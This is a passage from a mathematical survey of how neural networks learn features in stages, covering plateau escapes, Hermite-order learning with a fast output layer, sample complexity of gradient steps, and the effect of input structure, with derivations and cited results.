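| Larger initial weights | Shorter plateaus | Shorter plateaus |

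The results fit the theory well. When the strengths are equal, nothing separates the modes of a linear network, but the attention heads still activate one after another because they start at different lengths. Adding heads narrows the gaps between the largest starting lengths, which shortens the waits between activations.

### One drop can contain several features

A drop in the loss need not correspond to one feature of the target. Let the inputs be white and Gaussian, and let y = tanh(x_1) + ½ tanh(x_2). For a smooth activation with non-zero slope at zero, all small neurons turn towards g = E[y x], which here is proportional to (1, 0.5). In the first drop, the network therefore learns a combination of both coordinates in a fixed ratio.

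Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, show that this holds in deep networks with a single output. When the target is a sum of nonlinear functions of several directions, the network's overlaps with all of them grow together, with ratios set by the target and the input covariance. They also calculate how long the first plateau lasts when the first k layers start at a small scale ε and the others at order one:

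- for k = 1, a time of order 1/‖g‖
- for k = 2, a time of order log(1/ε)/‖g‖
- for k ≥ 3, a time of order ε^(−(k−2))/‖g‖

These times scale with ε as the waiting times above do, with k in place of κ. The total depth affects only the constants. The result requires g to be non-zero and covers only the first escape.

The dynamics after the first escape depend on the activation function. If one ReLU neuron's weights are a positive multiple of another's, the two stay proportional throughout training. A group of aligned ReLU neurons therefore acts as a single neuron and moves toward the best fit one neuron can give, which is typically the next saddle. Tanh does not scale with its input as ReLU does, so aligned tanh neurons of different lengths lose their alignment as they grow. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tanh networks probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general, even though their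 first phase looks the same.

### What is proved about the restart

There is no general proof that Alternating Gradient Flows tracks gradient flow, even for two-layer networks. Such a proof would have to show that the small neurons stay small and settle on directions while the network sits near a saddle, and that the network then moves to the saddle the algorithm predicts.

Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, prove the part about small neurons for a broad class of networks, including deep ones whose activation is a power of the ReLU. They consider saddles at which some hidden neurons have zero incoming and outgoing weights. If gradient flow starts close enough to such a saddle, it stays nearby for a long time, during which the small weights remain small but converge in direction.

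The earlier proofs near the origin assumed that the output scales as a fixed power of all the weights, which fails once some neurons are large. Near the saddle, however, the output is the sum of a part that does not depend on the small weights and a part that scales as a power of them. The small weights then follow gradient ascent on their correlation with the new residual.

Kumar and Haupt observed the escape only in experiments. Gradient descent left the saddle and approached another of the same type, and the neurons whose weights had shrunk to zero stayed at zero on the way. Kumar and Haupt describe saddle-to-saddle dynamics throughout training as an open problem, especially for deep networks.

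They also built a training method, Neuron Pursuit, on this idea. It starts with one neuron per layer, trains the network, adds a neuron with weights chosen from the analysis near the saddle, and trains again. Their experiments show that the method can learn, but because it imposes the sequence, they don't show whether ordinary training follows it.

### Accuracy can fall while the loss stands still

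So far, "learned" has meant that a feature is large enough to reduce the loss. A classifier's accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest score, so it can change while all the scores are still tiny. Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026), in *The Accuracy Well*, found that in networks trained from very small weights, accuracy often rises early, falls steeply, and recovers only much later. It rises while the loss still looks flat and reaches its low point at about the time the loss starts to drop.

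In a two-layer linear network with white inputs, the cause is that the singular modes grow at different rates. On average over the starting weights, and in suitable units of time, a mode of strength s contributes to the scores during the plateau in proportion to sinh(2st). For strengths 2 and 1, the ratio of the two contributions is 2.04 at t = 0.1, close to the target's ratio of 2. The scores are tiny but in nearly the right proportions, so a wide network can already classify well. By t = 3 the ratio is about 400, and the weaker mode hardly affects which class scores highest. It regains its influence only when the stronger mode has stopped growing and the weaker one catches up.

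Training accuracy can rise to 100%, fall to zero and return to 100%. This has been proved for a task that assigns each of p symbols a random output, in the limit of vanishing initial weights and then large p. An output shared by n symbols gives a mode of strength √n, so the modes for the most common outputs grow fastest. Random remnants of the initial weights grow with them and swamp the correct scores on all other symbols. The final recovery requires more than about 0.63p neurons. If every symbol has its own output, all modes have equal strength and the accuracy of a two-layer network never falls.

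Gusev and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in ReLU networks on MNIST and in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where training and test accuracy moved together. On MNIST it appeared with plain stochastic gradient descent, momentum and Adam, though the drop was smaller with Adam. The explanation is less secure for these networks. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, fewer neurons contributed to the class scores near the low point, and the predictions covered fewer classes. This is consistent with a few features temporarily dominating, but doesn't show which ones. The linear theory also doesn't explain why deeper linear networks lose accuracy even when all the strengths are equal.

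These results show that accuracy during a plateau is a poor measure of which features will last, and that the final classifier is not always the best one. On the random task, some narrow networks reached very high accuracy early, then settled at a much lower level after far longer training, even though their loss had fallen substantially.

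## Learning a curve along one hidden direction: constant, linear, then quadratic

A network whose weights start at ordinary size can also learn in steps if its output layer trains much faster than its hidden layer. Berthier and colleagues studied this case for single-index targets y = φ(u·x) with Gaussian inputs, where the network must find both the direction u and the curve φ. They proposed that the network learns the curve's Hermite components in order of degree, first the constant, then the linear part, then the quadratic part, and so on. They call this the canonical learning order.

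*Leveraging the two timescale regime to demonstrate convergence of neural networks* (2023) notes that practitioners often give the last layers a higher learning rate when they fine-tune a network. *Ultra-fast feature learning for the training of two-layer neural networks* (2025) studies the limit where the output weights train infinitely faster than the hidden features. Berthier and colleagues keep the ratio finite, which lets them give a time for each stage.

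### Two numbers per neuron

The network's output is again the mean over its neurons, and each hidden vector w_j keeps length one during training. The output weights start at random values of order one and train 1/ε times as fast as the hidden vectors, where ε is much smaller than 1.

In the limit of infinite width and dimension, we can describe each neuron by two numbers, its output weight a and its overlap s = u·w with the hidden direction u. The overlaps start at zero because a random vector in high dimension is almost perpendicular to u. The components of two neurons' hidden weight vectors perpendicular to u are also almost perpendicular to each other, so the inner product of the two vectors is the product of their overlaps.

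Let φ_k and σ_k be the Hermite coefficients of the curve and the activation, and let ⟨·⟩ again be the mean over neurons. The loss is then ½ Σ_k R_k², where

R_k = φ_k − σ_k ⟨a s^k⟩

is the residual at degree k. Each neuron follows

ε da/dt = Σ_{k≥0} σ_k s^k R_k

ds/dt = a (1 − s²) Σ_{k≥1} k σ_k s^{k−1} R_k.

In the first equation, σ_k s^k is the amount of the degree-k component in the neuron's activation, so the sum is again the activation's correlation with the residual. In the second, k σ_k s^{k−1} is the rate at which that amount changes with s. The factor 1 − s² appears because w has fixed length, so it cannot turn any further towards u once it points along u. Degree 0 is absent from the second equation because turning a neuron does not change its average activation.

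The network has fitted degree k when ⟨a s^k⟩ = φ_k/σ_k. The overlaps need not be close to 1, because many weakly aligned neurons with large output weights can give the same mean. According to Berthier and colleagues, gradient flow reaches solutions of this kind.

### The constant and linear parts

While all overlaps are near zero, only degree 0 affects the output weights:

ε da/dt = σ_0 (φ_0 − σ_0 ⟨a⟩).

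The output weights all shift by the same amount until their mean is φ_0/σ_0, which takes a time of order ε. The differences between neurons do not change.

These differences drive the next stage. Let b be a neuron's output weight minus the mean, and q its overlap minus the mean. With σ_1 and φ_1 positive, the leading equations are

ε db/dt = σ_1 φ_1 q and dq/dt = σ_1 φ_1 b,

and their solution is

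b = b_0 cosh(σ_1 φ_1 t/√ε) and q = √ε b_0 sinh(σ_1 φ_1 t/√ε).

A larger output weight makes the neuron turn faster, and a larger overlap makes its output weight grow faster. The mean output weight cannot grow this way, because any drift away from φ_0/σ_0 creates a constant residual that pushes it back. If all neurons started with the same output weight, there would be no exponential growth.

The product ⟨a s⟩ grows like √ε e^{2σ_1φ_1t/√ε}, so it reaches order one at about

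t = √ε log(1/ε) / (4 σ_1 φ_1).

The linear residual then vanishes and the growth stops, near t = 0.023 for ε = 0.0001 and unit coefficients. By then, typical output weights have grown to about 10 and typical overlaps to about 0.1, so the neurons are still around 84 degrees from u even though the network has fitted the linear part.

### Degree 2 and above

For a higher degree l, Berthier and colleagues kept only the terms of that degree. Before the network has fitted it, the equations are roughly

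ε da/dt = σ_l φ_l s^l and ds/dt = l σ_l φ_l a s^{l−1}.

After the previous stage, the overlaps are of order ε^{1/(2l)} and the output weights are of order ε^{−(l−1)/(2l)}, which makes ⟨a s^{l−1}⟩ of order one. Dividing each variable by its rate of change gives a timescale of ε^{1/(2l)} for both.

| Component | Time to learn it | Time for ε = 0.0001 | Typical a afterwards | Typical s afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
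| Constant | ε | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Linear | √ε log(1/ε)/(4σ_1φ_1) | 0.023 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Quadratic | ε^{1/4} | 0.1 | 22 | 0.22 |
| Cubic | ε^{1/6} | 0.22 | 32 | 0.32 |

Apart from the time for the linear part, all these values leave out unknown constants.

The logarithm appears only in the linear row because only that stage has exponential growth. The degree-l part of a neuron's utility is proportional to a s^l, which has total degree κ = l + 1 in a and s. The linear part is therefore the κ = 2 case from the last section, while l ≥ 2 gives κ ≥ 3, where growth is faster than exponential. With only quadratic terms and unit coefficients, a neuron that starts the stage at a = 10 and s = 0.1 diverges after a time of 0.062, and one that starts at twice those values diverges after 0.031. The drop in the loss is therefore short compared with the wait before it. Its predicted width is ε^{1/(l+1)},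 or about 0.046 for the quadratic part.

Successive stages also get closer together on a logarithmic scale. For the cubic part to take ten times as long to arrive as the quadratic part, ε would have to be 10⁻¹², ignoring constants. Berthier and colleagues therefore tested the order only up to degree 2. They simulated the reduced equations with ten ReLU neurons and the target h_0 − h_1 − ⅔h_2. The components arrived in order of degree, in well-separated phases when ε was 10⁻⁶. With 10 neurons, the loss curve of an actual network stayed close to that of the reduced equations at both ε = 1 and ε = 0.001, and with 50 neurons it was closer still.

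### Why the 2023 derivation was not a proof

Setting ε to zero in the first equation removes the derivative of a and leaves an algebraic condition. The solution for ε = 0 is therefore a poor guide to the solution for small ε. Mathematicians call this a singular perturbation.

Berthier and colleagues used matched asymptotic expansion, a standard technique, to divide training into time windows and solve a simpler problem in each. Within a window, we guess that a, s and t scale as certain powers of ε, keep the largest terms and solve the remaining equations. We find the powers by requiring the important terms to balance. In the linear stage, for example, a is of order one, s of order ε^δ and t of order ε^γ. The equation for a balances if 1 − γ = δ and the equation for s balances if δ = γ, so both exponents are ½. We find each window's starting values by matching its solution to the previous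 one where the two windows meet.

The method assumes that the true solution has this form and that the neglected terms stay negligible. Neither assumption is obviously true here, because the linear stage amplifies small differences, including any errors, by a factor of about ε^{−1/4}.

For degree 2 and above, Berthier and colleagues proved a theorem about a simplified model with only the degree-l terms, without carrying out the full expansion. They expected each stage to depend on earlier ones only through the sizes of a and s that those stages leave behind. In the simplified model, the network learns the degree-l component at the predicted time if a positive fraction of neurons have σ_l φ_l a s^l > 0. Neurons with the opposite sign can also learn it if their overlap is large enough relative to their output weight, because a then changes sign before s reaches zero. If all neurons fail both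 conditions, their overlaps shrink to zero and the network never learns the component. Berthier and colleagues recognised that an earlier stage might leave the neurons in this state, and did not rule it out.

### A proof for the constant and linear parts

Gerbelot and Mourrat (2026), in *Singular Perturbations and Hierarchical Learning in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved the first two stages for the full reduced equations, assuming that all the coefficients σ_k and φ_k are positive. Their main results hold for small enough ε:

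- For any η between 0 and 1, the mean output weight comes within about ε^η of φ_0/σ_0 by a time of about η ε log(1/ε)/σ_0².
- The network fits any fixed fraction of the linear part, such as 99%, by a time arbitrarily close to √ε log(1/ε)/(4σ_1φ_1) in relative terms. This confirms the 2023 formula, including the constant.
- By a larger multiple of √ε log(1/ε), the relative error in the linear part is down to ε^{1/4}.

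The proof compares the true solution with an idealised one that treats the constant and linear parts separately, and shows that the true solution stays inside a tube around the idealised curve. The tube's radius, which bounds the error, increases as the weights grow but stays small relative to their size.

The theorems concern infinitely wide networks in infinite dimension. Berthier and colleagues also bounded the distance to a finite network, but for small t their bound contains exp(Ct/ε²), where C is a constant. At ε = 0.0001 and t = 0.023, t/ε² is more than two million. Gerbelot and Mourrat note that such bounds are useful at these times only if the width and dimension grow exponentially in 1/ε. The simulations with 10 and 50 neurons suggest that the true error is far smaller than the bound.

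### The quadratic part depends on what came before

Gerbelot and Mourrat also found that the constant and linear components cannot be neglected at the quadratic stage. After the linear stage, the constant residual R_0 is of order √ε and the linear residual R_1 is of order ε^{1/4}. In the equation for s, however, R_1 is multiplied by a, which is of order ε^{−1/4}, so the linear term is of order one, like the quadratic term 2σ_2φ_2 a s. In the equation for a, the constant, linear and quadratic terms are all of order √ε.

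These small residuals keep the earlier components in place. When σ_2 and φ_2 are positive, the quadratic terms push every output weight up, which would raise ⟨a⟩ above φ_0/σ_0. Neurons with positive a and s grow while those with negative values shrink, so ⟨a s⟩ would soon rise too if the output weights started symmetric about their mean. The residuals turn slightly negative, which counteracts both effects.

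Gerbelot and Mourrat replaced the residuals with two time-dependent coefficients, chosen to hold ⟨a⟩ and ⟨a s⟩ exactly constant. They proved that this constrained system approximates the dynamics over times of order ε^{1/4}, with an error of order ε^{1/8} after rescaling. The result applies to truncated equations that omit the components above degree 2 and fix the quadratic residual at φ_2. It also holds only until the weights exceed a fixed multiple of their size at the start of the stage. They estimate that fitting the quadratic part requires output weights of order ε^{−1/3}, which is beyond that range, so the theorem does not show when the stage ends.

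In simulations with ε = 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, the model with only quadratic terms blew up much too early. The constrained system stayed much closer to the truncated equations, and the match improved as ε fell.

The simulations also showed a small fraction of neurons growing strongly while the rest rearranged. Suppose that a s = 1 for every neuron, with a = ±10 and s = ±0.1. If 1% of the neurons grow to a = 40 and s = 0.5, their contribution to the mean ⟨a s⟩ rises from 0.01 to 0.2, so the contribution of the other 99% must fall from 0.99 to 0.8 to keep the mean at 1. Gerbelot and Mourrat did not prove that the neurons split in this way.

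These findings cast doubt on the assumption that each stage from degree 2 up runs independently of the earlier ones. The 2023 theorem about the simplified model is still correct, but that model no longer describes the network well, and the constants in its predicted times are unreliable. The exponent ¼ for the quadratic part is still plausible because all the competing terms act on that time scale. The exponents for degree 3 and above are less certain because they assume that a typical neuron leaves the quadratic stage with a of order ε^{−1/3} and s of order ε^{1/6}, which may be wrong if only a few neurons grow.

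### When a coefficient is missing

The canonical order can also fail because the activation or the target lacks a Hermite component.

**If the activation has σ_k = 0**, the network's output never contains the degree-k component of the target, and the loss stays at or above φ_k²/2 however long training lasts. For example, the ReLU equals z/2 + |z|/2, so it has no odd components above degree 1, and a ReLU network without bias terms cannot learn the h_3 part of a curve.

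**The target has φ_1 = 0.** Every term in the equation for s contains an overlap, so the overlaps stay at zero, as with a missing staircase step, and the network learns only the constant. Berthier and colleagues prove this for targets that also have φ_0 = 0, but the argument here doesn't need that condition because φ_0 does not appear in the equation for s. In finite dimension, the network can again escape eventually.

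**The target has a gap at a higher degree,** as h_1 + h_3 does at degree 2. Berthier and colleagues expect the order to fail here too, but have only a heuristic argument. In their simplified model, the degree-2 terms would then only pull ⟨a s²⟩ back towards zero, so most neurons would never grow large enough for the cubic stage. This argument also treats the stages as independent, so the same objection applies to it as to the rest of the simplified model. The theorems of Gerbelot and Mourrat do not cover this case, because they assume that every coefficient is positive.

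## From continuous time to finite steps and finite samples

Real training takes finite steps and uses only n examples, which adds two kinds of error to the expansion. A large step misses the corrections that gradient flow makes as the weights change, and a noisy sample mean replaces each population average. In high dimension, the sampling noise is usually the larger problem, because it accumulates over d coordinates while the signal lies along only a few directions.

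### One large step

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, worked out what a single gradient step does when n, d and the width m grow in proportion. The hidden vectors start random with length about 1, the output weights a_j have size about 1/√m, and the output starts near zero. One step of size η on the hidden layer then adds to each w_j the vector

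η a_j (1/n) Σ_i y_i σ′(w_j·x_i) x_i.

For Gaussian inputs, w_j·x is close to a standard Gaussian variable z, so the slope σ′(w_j·x) has mean E[σ′(z)]. This mean equals σ_1, the activation's linear Hermite coefficient. If we replace the slope by its mean, the change becomes

η σ_1 a_j ĝ, with ĝ = (1/n) Σ_i y_i x_i.

This is the leading term of the small-time expansion, a m_1 g t, with the step size in place of t, the mean slope in place of the slope at zero, and a sample average in place of g. Ba and colleagues prove that the rest of the update is only about 1/√n times the size of the whole update, ignoring logarithms.

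Sampling noise enters through ĝ. Each of its d coordinates has an error with variance of about E[y²]/n, so

‖ĝ‖² ≈ ‖g‖² + E[y²] d/n.

With as many samples as dimensions, the noise in ĝ is at least as long as the signal, since ‖g‖² can't exceed E[y²].

### When the spike stands out

All neurons move along the same vector ĝ, so the step adds a matrix of rank one to the random starting weights. Random matrix theory calls this a spike. The singular values of the starting matrix, which measure how much it stretches different directions, fill a band with upper edge 1 + √(m/d). The spike has strength

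θ = η σ_1 ‖ĝ‖,

and it produces a singular value outside the band if θ > (m/d)^{1/4}. A spike can therefore stand out even if it is weaker than the largest random singular value. For m = d, the band ends at 2 but a strength above 1 is enough.

Ba and colleagues also give the angle between the outlying singular vector and g. For m = d, the squared cosine is

(‖g‖²/‖ĝ‖²) (1 − 1/θ²).

The first factor accounts for sampling noise in ĝ, and the second for the random starting weights. Suppose that E[y²] = 1, the linear part of the target accounts for half of this, and σ_1 = 0.6, which is about right for tanh. With n = 4d, the spike appears at η ≈ 1.9, and at η = 4 the singular vector is 44 degrees from g. A larger step cannot bring the angle below 35 degrees, because the remaining error comes from sampling noise. With n = 40d, that limit falls to about 13 degrees.

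If the target has no linear part, the formula still gives a spike once η is large enough (about 3.3 for n = 4d), but its singular vector is pure noise. An outlier in a weight matrix therefore does not by itself show that the network has learned a feature of the target.

### How much one step improves the predictions

To see whether the spike helps, Ba and colleagues fitted the output weights to fresh data by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The result depends on the step size:

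- If η is of order one, each neuron moves by only about 1/√m, though their common movement can still create a spike. The features improve on random ones, but the network cannot beat the best linear predictor on the inputs. This remains true after any fixed number of such steps.
- If η is of order √m, each neuron moves by about its own length. For some pairs of activation and link function, the network then beats the best linear predictor, given enough samples per dimension. When both are the error function, its error falls like d/n.

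Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, used one gradient step to find several directions at once. They first subtracted the constant and linear parts from the labels, so that g is close to zero. The leading part of a neuron's gradient is then proportional to M w, where M = E[y x xᵀ] as before. They also chose a weight penalty that exactly cancels the old weights in this step. Each new hidden vector is therefore M times a random vector, plus noise, and lies close to the target's subspace.

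For a random unit vector w, M w has length about 1/√d. The sampling noise has length √(d/n), so the signal is larger than the noise when n exceeds about d². Damian and colleagues prove that about d²r + d r^p samples are enough to learn a polynomial of degree p in r directions, if M has full rank on those directions. Kernel methods need about d^p. For d = 100, r = 2 and p = 4, and ignoring constants, the network needs about 22,000 samples and kernel methods need 100 million. Once the network has found the subspace, it can learn a new polynomial on the same directions from about r^p further samples, regardless of d.

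Damian and colleagues construct polynomials of a single direction that violate the rank condition and appear to require at least d^{p/2} samples. Their bound covers methods that use only noisy averages of the label times a function of the input, and its extension to gradient descent is heuristic.

According to Moniri and Hassani's *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (2026), *How two-layer neural networks learn, one (giant) step at a time* (Dandi et al., 2023) shows that one step with n proportional to d can learn only a single direction, and that a single-index target with information exponent k requires about d^k samples. The exponent comes from comparing signal with noise. A random neuron has overlap 1/√d with the hidden direction, so its gradient along that direction has size d^{−(k−1)/2}, which exceeds the noise √(d/n) only if n is greater than d^k.

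### A second step, on old or new data

Moniri and Hassani then analysed a second step for networks whose width is proportional to d and n. The hidden vectors have already moved along ĝ, so the slope σ′(w·x) now contains powers of ĝ·x. The second gradient therefore contains the vectors

ĝ_k = (1/n) Σ_i y_i (ĝ·x_i)^k x_i.

For k = 1 and k = 2, these are the sample versions of M g and E[y (g·x)² x], the next statistics in the small-time expansion.

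Whether these vectors produce visible spikes depends on the step sizes. Let the two steps have sizes m^α and m^β, with both exponents below ½. The k-th vector comes with k + 1 factors of a_j instead of one, and each extra factor scales it by 1/√m. Its spike has strength about m^{β − k(½ − α)}, so the second step adds spikes for every k up to β/(½ − α), within the degree of the activation. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.4, these are k = 1 and k = 2. If α + β is below ½, the second step adds no new directions, and two steps on the same data amount to one step of their combined size.

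The spikes do not necessarily align with useful directions. Moniri and Hassani studied targets that are sums of functions, each depending on a single direction. The network can align with a direction whose function has no linear part if the second step reuses the first batch, but never if it uses a fresh one. The difference arises because ĝ includes each training input multiplied by its label. For a training input x_i, ĝ·x_i therefore includes the term y_i ‖x_i‖²/n, or about (d/n) y_i. As a result, ĝ_2 contains (d/n)² y_i³ x_i, and the cube of a label can have a linear part even if the label has none. For example, when y = h_3(z), the average of y³ z is about 22.

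They tested this with an h_3 target, tanh activation, 40,000 samples, 14,000 dimensions and 20,000 neurons. After two steps on the same batch, the weights had two outlying singular values instead of one, as predicted. The k = 1 spike is missing because tanh is odd. The second singular vector aligned with the hidden direction when the batch was reused, but not with a fresh batch. In both cases the leading singular vector was ĝ, which is noise for this target.

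On fresh data, a second step can still find some directions that are uncorrelated with the label. In the earlier example y = x_1 + x_1 x_2, M g points along x_2, so a second step can find x_2. This does not contradict the negative result, because the target is the sum of a function of x_1 + x_2 and a function of x_1 − x_2, each with a linear part.

### Why online training needs about d^(k−1) samples

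Online training takes many small steps, each on one new sample. It needs fewer samples than one giant step because the signal grows as the neuron turns. Let s be the overlap between a unit-length neuron and the hidden direction, starting at 1/√d. Leaving out constants, one step of size η raises s by η s^{k−1} on average. As with a single product of coordinates in the staircase section, the steps must be small enough that noise does not overwhelm the starting overlap. The number of steps, and so of samples, is again about d^{k−1} for k above 2. It is about d log d for k = 2, where the overlap grows exponentially, and about d for k = 1.

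| Information exponent | One large step | Online training | Online training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | d | d |
| 2 | d² | d log d | d |
| 3 | d³ | d² | d^1.5 |
| 4 | d⁴ | d³ | d² |

The last column gives the count, ignoring logarithms, for a modified algorithm that smooths the loss. For k of 2 or more, this count is d^{k/2}, which *From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) describes as the best possible for methods that use only correlations between the label and functions of the input.

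### How reused data and larger steps lower the exponent

An algorithm that can transform the label first may do much better. The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent among all transformations T(y) of the label. For y = h_3(z) it is 1 instead of 3, because y³ has a linear part in z. For y = z² it stays at 2, because z and −z give the same y, so no function of y correlates with z.

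Two gradient steps on the same example transform the label automatically. The first, of size η, changes the neuron's input on that example from w·x to about w·x + η d y σ′(w·x), because ‖x‖² is close to d. The slope in the second gradient therefore contains powers of y, and the update contains

y, (ηd) y², (ηd)² y³ and so on,

each multiplied by a function of w·x. If ηd is of order one, the transformed labels carry as much weight as the original. Tsiolis and colleagues prove that the sample count then depends on the generative exponent k*, and is about d^{k*−1}, or d if that is larger. As η shrinks, the count returns to the information exponent's d^{k−1}. For the h_3 target in 1,000 dimensions, this is the difference between about a thousand and a million samples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

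For h_3, we estimate that the change happens at about η = d^{−3/2}, or 0.00003 for d = 1,000. The y term gives a signal of about s² = 1/d at the start, and the y³ term gives about (ηd)², which is larger once η exceeds d^{−3/2}.

Full-batch gradient flow reuses all its data at every moment, yet the best known upper bounds on the number of samples it needs still depend on the information exponent. Tsiolis and colleagues take this as a sign that reusing data is not enough and that the steps must also be large. But these upper bounds do not show that gradient flow needs that many samples.

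They also found a way to transform labels without reusing data. Each example first updates the output weight with a large step and then updates the hidden weights. The new output weight contains η y σ(w·x), so the hidden update contains a y² term. Nearly d samples are then enough if the square of the link function has information exponent 1 or 2. The square of h_3 has exponent 2. A fast output layer, which set the order of learning in the last section, can also change which targets can be learned with this many samples.

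### A threshold in the number of samples per dimension

These exponents leave out constants. For y = z², both exponents are 2, and the practical question is how many samples a network needs as a multiple of d. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, determined this multiple for full-batch gradient descent with n/d fixed and only the hidden layer trained.

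Montanari and Wang divide the target's directions into easy and hard ones. A direction is hard if the input's component along it has mean zero even when we know the label and the components along the other relevant directions. For example, if the label is a generic symmetric function of z_1 and z_2, then z_1 + z_2 is easy and z_1 − z_2 is hard. In the first few steps the gradient is large, and under suitable conditions the network learns the easy directions. They prove that after any fixed number of steps, the weights are still almost perpendicular to every hard direction.

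After that the gradient is small and the curvature of the loss takes over. The relevant matrix is the Hessian, which contains the loss's second derivatives. For one neuron it has the form

(1/n) Σ_i c_i x_i x_iᵀ,

where c_i depends on the label and on the neuron's current output. For a small neuron with σ′(0) = 0, it is proportional to a sample version of M with transformed labels. If n/d is above a threshold, the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue outside the random band, and its eigenvector is partly aligned with the hard directions. The loss falls along this eigenvector, so a tiny component of size 1/√d can grow exponentially and become large after about log d steps. Below the threshold, no such eigenvector exists.

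For y = z², a single neuron with GELU activation has a predicted threshold of n/d ≈ 6.0. With 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions and 60 runs per setting, the success rate rose sharply near that value. A different activation, approximately quadratic near zero, lowered the threshold to 3.6.

Both values are far above the optimum of 0.5, where a spectral method with ideal coefficients c_i starts to work. The loss and activation fix the network's coefficients at values that are not ideal. Early overfitting raises the threshold further. For the GELU neuron, the threshold computed from the Hessian rises from 4.35 at the start to 5.85 after ten steps. For targets with several directions, Krzakala, Mergny and Piccolo (2026) identified the best coefficients, which can be matrices, in *Spectral Phase Transitions in Gaussian Multi-Index Models*. They also proved the value of n/d at which the resulting method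 starts to find the hidden subspace. This threshold is a benchmark for networks that must learn more than one direction.

Montanari and Wang use their threshold to explain grokking, in which training loss falls early and test loss much later. In their account, the network first overfits without learning the hard direction, and test loss falls once negative curvature has moved the weights toward that direction. In simulations with 5,000 dimensions, a GELU neuron never learned the direction at n/d = 5, but did so after about 300 steps at n/d = 10 and about 100 steps at n/d = 15. At n/d = 50 it learned quickly, with almost no gap between training and test loss.

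The change in the Hessian is proved under technical assumptions, but the claim that it controls later training is supported only by a heuristic argument and these simulations. The grokking experiments use single neurons on a simple target, so they show one way a delay can arise but not that grokking in larger networks has the same cause.

### Two ReLU neurons: the whole path

In one small case, theory covers the later stage too. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, studied the target

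y = σ(v_1·x) + σ(v_2·x)

for Gaussian inputs, where σ is the ReLU and v_1 and v_2 are unit vectors at most 90 degrees apart. The network also has two ReLU neurons, with output weights fixed at 1, and trains by gradient flow from small weights.

The target is symmetric in v_1 and v_2, so the bisector v_1 + v_2 is easier to learn than the difference v_1 − v_2. While the weights are small, each neuron moves to increase its own correlation with the label, which is highest along the bisector. Both neurons turn towards the bisector and grow until their sum fits the target as well as the best single neuron could. When v_1 and v_2 are perpendicular, this fit removes about 87% of the initial loss.

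The network is now near a saddle. The correlation with the label still pulls both neurons to the bisector, but each neuron's gradient also depends on what the other has already fitted. This interaction makes a small difference between them along v_1 − v_2 grow, and one neuron moves to v_1 while the other moves to v_2.

Li and colleagues prove that, as long as both neurons are non-zero, every stationary point other than the exact solution has a direction of negative curvature, so none of these points is a local minimum. Gradient flow reaches the solution from typical starting weights, and for a particular kind of starting weights they bound the escape time by a multiple of log d.

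This second stage recovers v_1 and v_2 themselves, whereas the one-step results find only the subspace they span. Zhou and Ge point out that a network whose hidden weights are frozen after the first step needs about (1/ε)^{O(r)} neurons to reach error ε on r directions, while continued training needs a width that doesn't depend on ε. But the two-neuron analysis assumes exact averages over the data, so it does not show how many samples the split requires.

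## When the inputs themselves have structure

Most of the results so far assume white or independent inputs, so the order of learning depends only on the target and the network. Real inputs vary more in some directions than in others, form clusters, and have correlated coordinates. This structure affects the averages that drive early training, g = E[y x] and M = E[y x xᵀ], and can change which feature grows first.

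### High-variance directions get a head start

Suppose the target is linear, y = β·x, and the inputs have mean zero and covariance Σ. Then g = E[x xᵀ]β = Σβ. For example, let x_1 and x_2 be independent with coefficient 1 each, but let x_1 have variance 4 and x_2 have variance 1. A unit change in either coordinate changes the label by the same amount, yet g = (4, 1). Small neurons therefore turn toward a direction about 14 degrees from the first axis, while β lies at 45 degrees.

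Part of this preference is reasonable, because x_1 accounts for four fifths of the label's variance. But the preference remains when β = (½, 1), where each coordinate accounts for half of the variance and g = (2, 1). It also depends on the units of measurement. If we express x_1 in units half as large, its values and its entry in g both double, although the task is the same.

In the linear network with fixed output weights from earlier, the fraction of the coefficient for a direction with variance v that the network has learned by time t is 1 − e^{−svt}. With s = 1 and β = (1, 1), the network has learned half of the first coefficient at t = 0.17 and half of the second at t = 0.69. By t = 3 it has learned 95% of the second. The variances therefore affect the order in which the network learns the coefficients, but they change the final solution only if training stops early.

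*The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026) studies a linear network in which both layers start small. As in the earlier linear networks with correlated inputs, the hidden weights turn from g towards β only as the loss falls. In the example, the best predictor along (4, 1) explains 89% of the label's variance, even though its coefficient on x_2 is 0.26 instead of 1. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned both directions.

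With several outputs, the hidden layer can learn many directions at different speeds. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) analyzes this in a two-layer linear network whose input variances decay as a power law. The hidden-layer variances also follow a power law, whose exponent changes during training. The change extends over a broad range of directions only if the network has at least as many outputs as inputs.

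Input variance has a stronger effect on quadratic features. For Gaussian inputs and centred labels, M = ΣHΣ, where H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the target. If y is x_1² + x_2² minus its mean, with the same variances of 4 and 1, M has diagonal entries 32 and 2. These entries set the exponential growth rates of the weights, so the weights on x_1 grow at 16 times the rate of those on x_2. If the labels are not centred, M also contains E[y]Σ, which changes growth most along high-variance directions, even if the label does not depend on them.

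### Clusters and one gradient step

Suppose the inputs form two equally large classes with labels +1 and −1. Then g is half the difference between the class means, and M is half the difference between the classes' second-moment matrices. The next statistic in the expansion, E[y (g·x)² x], depends on third moments, and each further power of t adds moments of a higher order. If both class means are zero, as with four clusters in an XOR pattern, g vanishes and the first signal comes from M.

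Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks after One Gradient Step*, studied inputs drawn from a mixture of mean-zero Gaussian clusters, each with variance 1 in most directions and a larger variance in a few. The label depends either on one direction of the input or on the cluster. The network width, input dimension and number of samples grow in proportion. They train the hidden layer with one gradient step, then fit the output layer by ridge regression on fresh data.

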